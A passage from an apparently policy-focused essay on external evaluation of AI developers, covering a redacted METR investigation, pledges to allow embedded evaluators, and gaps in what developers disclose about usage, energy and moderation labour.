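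McCandlish defends the cuts by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was investigating. That is a serious reason not to publish the details, but it does not explain why a government or a second group of evaluators, bound to secrecy, should not check METR's work. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to demand the full report.

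Several developers have since accepted the idea of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access. Anthropic committed to this in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the pace of development. McCandlish describes the commitment as separate from the METR investigation. Later that month, leading technology companies signed a White House accord that also called for embedded evaluators, though it is only "morally binding", Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188*. By December, OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluation, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, and Amodei had published a second essay on what legislation should include.

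The effect of developers' pledges to give evaluators access depends on terms that the pledges can leave vague. Evaluators may see everything and still be unable to publish it, or may lose access if they publish something unwelcome. The METR investigation is a useful minimum standard for these pledges, because METR could at least tell readers what it had seen and where the gaps were. A law could require every developer to allow that much, including those that would not volunteer.

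### The division of labour proposed in 2023

Weidinger and colleagues expected AI developers to test capabilities, the companies that build applications to study users, and governments and other outsiders to study society. In practice, however, outsiders in 2026 do much of the detailed testing of bias and unequal performance, although developers know their models best. Anthropic and OpenAI both build the models and run the applications, so they hold the records of how people use them, but outside researchers ran the trials of medical advice and persuasion. The best evidence on young workers came from a payroll company's data rather than an AI developer's.

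Outsiders did this work because they could recruit participants or obtain records from somebody else. Where only the developer has the records, as with energy use, moderation labour and most chat logs, there is usually no substitute. Reuel and colleagues found poor disclosure in those same areas. They propose standard templates, secure ways to report energy use, and legal protection for companies that disclose problems in good faith. Protection might persuade a company that fears embarrassment, but one that publishes only what a regulator demands, as the interviewee described, would probably have to be legally required to disclose more.
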